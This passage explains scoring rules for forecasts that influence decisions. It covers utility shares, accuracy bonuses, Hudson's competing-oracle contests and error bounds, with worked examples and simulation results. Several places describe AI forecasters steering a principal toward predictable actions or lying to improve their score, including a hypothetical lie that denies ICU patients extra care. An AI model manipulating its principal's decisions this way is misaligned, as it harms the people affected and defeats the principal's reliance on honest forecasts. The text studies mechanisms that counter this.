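Weighted scores require a principal who will follow the random draw, and divergence estimates require several cases under one forecast. A principal who decides only once and always takes the action that looks best can instead pay the forecaster according to how good the outcome is, make two forecasters compete, or accept forecasts that are slightly wrong.

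### Paying a share of the principal's utility

In the running example, the forecaster steers toward action 1 because its outcome is easier to predict. This motive disappears if the principal pays the forecaster a fixed share of its utility, regardless of accuracy. Suppose success is worth 1 to the principal, failure is worth 0, and the forecaster gets 10%. An honest report leads to action 0 and an expected payment of 0.05, while reporting success probabilities of 0.2 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1 leads to action 1 and an expected payment of only 0.025.

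However, the forecaster has no reason to get the numbers right, because reporting 0.9 and 0.1 leads to the same action and payment as reporting the truth. Boeken and colleagues prove that this *utility score* is proper if forecast-invariance holds and the principal takes the action with the highest forecast utility, but it is not strictly proper. Without forecast-invariance, the forecaster may even lie for the principal's benefit, for example by predicting a large wave of infections so that people stay at home.

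In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the principal can also learn its expected utility by selling the forecaster shares in that utility at a rising price. Suppose a whole share pays 1 after a success and the price per share equals the amount already bought, so that $f$ shares cost $f^2/2$. The forecaster buys until the price reaches the chance of success, so the principal can read that chance from the final price.

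Under action 0, the forecaster buys half a share for 0.125. It is worth 0.25 on average, so the expected profit is 0.125. Under action 1, the forecaster buys a quarter of a share and expects a profit of only 0.031. The better action is more profitable, so the forecaster recommends it. The payment is

$$f y-\tfrac12 f^2\;=\;\tfrac12\bigl[\,y-(f-y)^2\,\bigr],$$

which is half the principal's utility plus half the Brier score. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from degenerate cases, every proper payment for a recommendation and a forecast amounts to giving or selling such shares, on terms that do not depend on the action.

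The expected utility determines the whole forecast only for a yes-or-no event. For example, a project that always earns 5 has the same expected profit as one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no proper payment can strictly reward the forecaster for distinguishing between the two.

To see why, suppose an honest forecast of the safe project earned more than an honest forecast of the gamble. The forecaster would recommend the safe project even if the gamble's expected profit were slightly higher. To prevent this for every pair of actions, the principal must pay the same on average for all honest forecasts with the same expected utility. Savage's convex function is then constant across these forecasts, and so are its tangents. A forecast with the right expected utility but the wrong probabilities therefore earns as much on average as an honest one.

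The restriction does not apply to events that the decision cannot affect. If the principal will see a market survey before deciding, it can use any strictly proper rule to pay for a forecast of the survey's result.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add that when there are several experts, the principal must not let anyone sell shares short, because an expert who profits from failure would recommend the action most likely to fail. This rules out the usual market payment for lowering an estimate that is too high. For example, under the price schedule above, an expert who lowered a forecast from 0.8 to 0.6 would receive 0.14 after a failure and pay 0.06 after a success.

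### Adding a small reward for accuracy

Boeken and colleagues avoid the restriction by assuming that the principal knows a number $\Delta > 0$ such that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than $\Delta$. Suppose that utility and a strictly proper score both lie between 0 and 1, and that the principal pays the forecaster the utility plus $\Delta$ times the score for the action taken. If the forecaster steers the principal to a worse action, the expected utility falls by more than $\Delta$ and the score term rises by at most $\Delta$, so the expected payment falls. Because the score is strictly proper, only the correct forecast for the best action maximizes the expected payment.

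In the running example, the gap is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so $\Delta$ must be smaller than that. The table uses $\Delta = 0.2$ and takes 1 minus the Brier loss as the score.

| Forecasts for actions 0 and 1 | Action taken | Expected utility | Expected reward for accuracy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 (correct) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1625 | 0.4125 |
| 0.6 and 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.148 | 0.648 |

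The limit is stricter than this example requires. When utility is either success or failure, the Brier score works with any positive $\Delta$ up to 1, however close the actions are, because the expected total rises with the chance of success. A $\Delta$ of 1 gives twice the share payment above.

The gap matters when there are more than two possible outcomes. The Brier loss is then half the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the outcome. Suppose a third action always brings a partial success worth 0.48. The forecast for this action can be perfect, so recommending it earns a score of 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68, more than the 0.65 for action 0, which is the better action. The principal would have to lower $\Delta$ below 0.02, and an error of 0.1 in the forecast for action 0 would then lower the forecaster's score by less than 0.0002.

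The principal also needs to know the gap before hearing any forecasts. Boeken and colleagues suggest this requirement may be reasonable when deciding whether to take a high-risk, high-reward action, such as a risky operation. If the two best actions might be nearly equal, the principal has to choose between a negligible reward for accuracy and some risk of steering.

### Scoring two forecasters against each other

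Both methods require the principal to put a number on its utility. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that some outcomes could change the principal's values or its ability to report them. Hudson instead proposes having two or more AI oracles compete.

With two forecasters, each receives its own ordinary score minus the other's. If they report $f_1$ and $f_2$ for the action taken, and its true chance of success is $p$, the first forecaster's expected payment under the Brier score is

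$$\begin{aligned}
&\bigl[p(1-p)+(p-f_2)^2\bigr]-\bigl[p(1-p)+(p-f_1)^2\bigr]\\
&=\;(p-f_2)^2-(p-f_1)^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The entropy cancels, as it does in a divergence estimate, but here a single case is enough. An easier event raises both scores equally, so it gives neither forecaster an advantage.

The principal still needs a rule for disagreements. Hudson's main rule is *optimistic*. The principal believes the more favorable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose both forecasters understate action 0, reporting 0.2 for it and 0.25 for action 1. The principal takes action 1, and each forecaster expects zero. If one switches to the true 0.5 for action 0, the principal takes action 0, and that forecaster expects to gain 0.3² = 0.09 from the other's error. Now suppose both overstate action 1 by reporting 0.6. If one switches to the true 0.25, the principal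 still takes action 1 because of the other's 0.6, and the forecaster who switched expects to gain 0.35² = 0.1225.

The general proof has the same form. In an *equilibrium*, no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. Each forecaster could get zero by copying its rival, so each must expect at least zero. Since the payments sum to zero, each expects exactly zero. If a lie led the principal to the wrong action, one forecaster could expect more than zero by telling the truth, so no equilibrium contains such a lie. The principal therefore always takes its preferred action, and both forecasts for that action are correct.

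Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. A single forecaster with an ordinary score does better if they get no extra care, because its expected Brier loss is then 0.09 instead of 0.16. It can prevent this care by claiming that extra care would raise the risk above 90%. If a second forecaster competes with the first, it can win by contradicting the lie, and the patients then get the extra care.

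Hudson also proves that the only symmetric scoring rules that achieve this result are zero-sum rules of this kind, with or without an added term that depends on the other forecasters' reports. Without such a term or a fixed fee, honest forecasters earn zero on average.

### Forecasts for the rejected actions

The contest also limits lies about rejected actions, though only loosely. If one forecaster's report for a rejected action is far enough off, the other can exaggerate that action's prospects until the principal takes it and still get the better score. In the running example, the exaggerated forecast for action 1 must be just above 0.5, which is 0.25 too high. Under the Brier score, this forecast can't beat any report from 0 to 0.5, because those are all at least as close to the truth. Under the logarithmic score, it beats reports below about 0.08.

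A principal can make honesty strictly optimal for every action by always taking an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. But Hudson points out that the slightest noise in the forecasts would then make the choice of action essentially random. A less fragile option is for the principal to randomize only among actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Under mild conditions on the decision rule, this makes forecasts correct for all those actions, without the full support that weighted scores need.

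The principal can choose among 1,000 actions in ten rounds instead of asking about each action separately. In each round, it divides the remaining actions into two halves, asks what would happen if it chose from each, and keeps the better half. The forecasters still have no reason to steer the choice, because they can foresee which action the principal would eventually choose from each half.

### When one forecaster knows more

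Hudson's theorem assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. The hiring example shows why this assumption matters. The last expert knew more about developer A than the market did and could profit from that knowledge only if A got the job.

Suppose the second forecaster sincerely believes that action 1 succeeds with probability 0.55 instead of 0.25. An optimistic principal takes action 1, because a lower forecast from anyone else cannot override one that is too high. The better-informed forecaster has no incentive to correct the error anyway, since it gains 0.3² = 0.09 from its rival's mistake.

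Averaging the forecasts does not solve the problem. If both forecasters report what they believe, the averages are 0.5 for action 0 and 0.4 for action 1, so the principal correctly takes action 0. But if the first forecaster knows about its rival's mistake, it can report 0.29 for action 0, which lowers the average for that action to 0.395. The principal then takes action 1, and the first forecaster gains 0.09.

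Hudson proves that averaging works for two equally informed forecasters if the principal maximizes expected utility. With more forecasters, it can fail. If five forecasters all report 0 for action 0 and 0.25 for action 1, no single forecaster can profit by correcting the first number. Even if one reported 1 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, the two averages would only tie at 0.2. Two forecasters working together could correct the first number.

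### Experiments with competing models

Hudson tested the contest in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly initialized neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated principal favored actions with higher forecast utility. Hudson deliberately let each model learn from its influence on the principal's choice during training.

Models trained on an ordinary score steered the principal toward predictable actions, so they became the most accurate about the actions it chose. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the principal's utility stopped improving. Models trained in a contest kept getting more accurate, and the principal's utility kept rising. In one version of the contest, each model competed against a frozen copy of itself. In another, random changes inside a single model produced two different competing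 forecasts.

A second experiment started with models that had already learned to steer. Competing against an exact copy had about the same effect as removing their influence on the principal's choice from the training signal. This is expected because identical forecasts tie under every action, so a model gains nothing by changing the action. Competition between two different forecasts reduced steering faster and gave the principal significantly more utility than removing the influence did.

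These results are encouraging for forecasters that start from the same model, but they provide little evidence about independent experts with different knowledge. The simulated principal also chose actions at random, favoring those that looked better, so the main experiments did not test a principal who always takes the best-looking action.

### Dividing the work between two forecasters

A simpler method for a principal with two forecasters is to ask the first for a recommendation and pay it a share of the principal's utility. It then asks the second what will happen if the principal follows the recommendation, and pays the second using an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule. The second forecaster cannot affect the choice. In the running example, the first recommends action 0 and the second reports 0.5. Both remain honest even if they have different information, which the contest cannot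 guarantee.

Unlike the contest, this arrangement requires the principal to measure its utility, but only for the outcome that occurs. In the contest, the principal has to compare whole distributions of possible outcomes. That may be harder, and a forecaster may find it easier to make a distribution look good than to make the actual result good.

The contest suits a wider range of preferences than giving the forecaster a share of the result. Hudson's main theorem requires only that the principal can consistently rank the forecast distributions, so a principal who cares mostly about the worst case can use the contest. A forecaster with a share of the average result would recommend too much risk for that principal.

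### Accepting a limited error

Oesterheld and colleagues, who are also concerned with oracles, study how wrong a forecast can be if the principal still uses an ordinary proper score. They consider a single forecast rather than one for each action, and allow it to influence the outcome by any route.

For a yes-or-no event, let $h(f)$ be the true probability after a forecast of $f$, and let $G$ be Savage's convex function for the scoring rule. Raising the forecast slightly changes the expected score at the rate

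$$G''(f)\,\bigl(h(f)-f\bigr)\;+\;G'(f)\,h'(f).$$

The first term is the effect on accuracy, and the second is the gain or loss from changing the outcome. Unless the best report is 0 or 1, the two terms cancel there, so

$$f-h(f)\;=\;h'(f)\,\frac{G'(f)}{G''(f)}.$$

Under the Brier score, the fraction is $f-\frac12$, so the error is the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from one half. In the earlier coin example, the influence is 0.2 and the best report is 0.833, so the error is 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067.

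If the influence is never stronger than $L$, the error is at most $L/2$ under the Brier score and about $0.22L$ under the logarithmic score. When a principal switches actions at a threshold, the true probability jumps, so no such $L$ exists and the bounds do not apply.

In simulations with two outcomes and a linear response, the largest errors matched the Brier bound for influences up to 0.5. With five outcomes, the bound exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average, but the errors were still substantial. Half of the distances between the report and the resulting distribution were above 0.076, and a quarter were above 0.138. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that errors of more than 5–10% are common in their toy setting.

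### Scoring rules that shrink the error

With two outcomes, the principal can make the error as small as it likes by choosing a rule for which $G'/G''$ is small. If $G'(f)=e^{Kf}$, this ratio is $1/K$ everywhere. With $K=20$, the best report in the coin example is 0.7625 and the true chance is 0.7525, so the error falls to 0.01.

The drawback is that the penalty for a small error depends heavily on the true probability. It is about 28 times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, and almost nine million times as large at 0.9 as at 0.1. An AI system trained on this score might learn very little about unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this problem, and that the ratio between the penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

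The rule also favors some correct forecasts over others. The exponential rule above rewards forecasts that make the event more likely, while its mirror image, with $G'(f)=-e^{-Kf}$, rewards forecasts that make it less likely. In the bank example, where the Brier score leads the newspaper's AI to predict a run with certainty, the mirrored rule with $K=20$ leads it to report about 7.6%. The actual chance of a run is then 9.2%. To choose this rule, the newspaper has to know that a run is the bad outcome, which is part of the knowledge that the utility score requires.

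With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of influence. For three outcomes, the possible forecasts fill a triangle instead of a line, and $G$ forms a bowl above it. To keep the error small in every direction, the bowl's contour lines would have to curve tightly everywhere. Such lines close into tiny loops, and nested loops that small cannot fill the triangle. When the influence is weak, the best achievable bound on the error shrinks no faster than in proportion to the influence.

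A market can reduce each forecaster's influence instead. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if every trader has little weight, the equilibrium forecast is close to a correct one, because no trader can change the outcome much. If several forecasts would be correct, as in the bank example, the market may still settle on a harmful one.

### What replaces the random draw

Rewarding a forecaster with a share of the principal's utility requires a way to measure that utility. A company can use the profit in its accounts, but a government may be unable to put a number on the harm from a pandemic. Making forecasters compete requires rivals with the same knowledge, which a developer can easily get by copying a model but a hospital would struggle to find among its doctors. Bounds on the error help only if the forecast has little effect on the outcome, which is rarely true when the principal uses it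 to choose an action. Weighted scores require none of these conditions.
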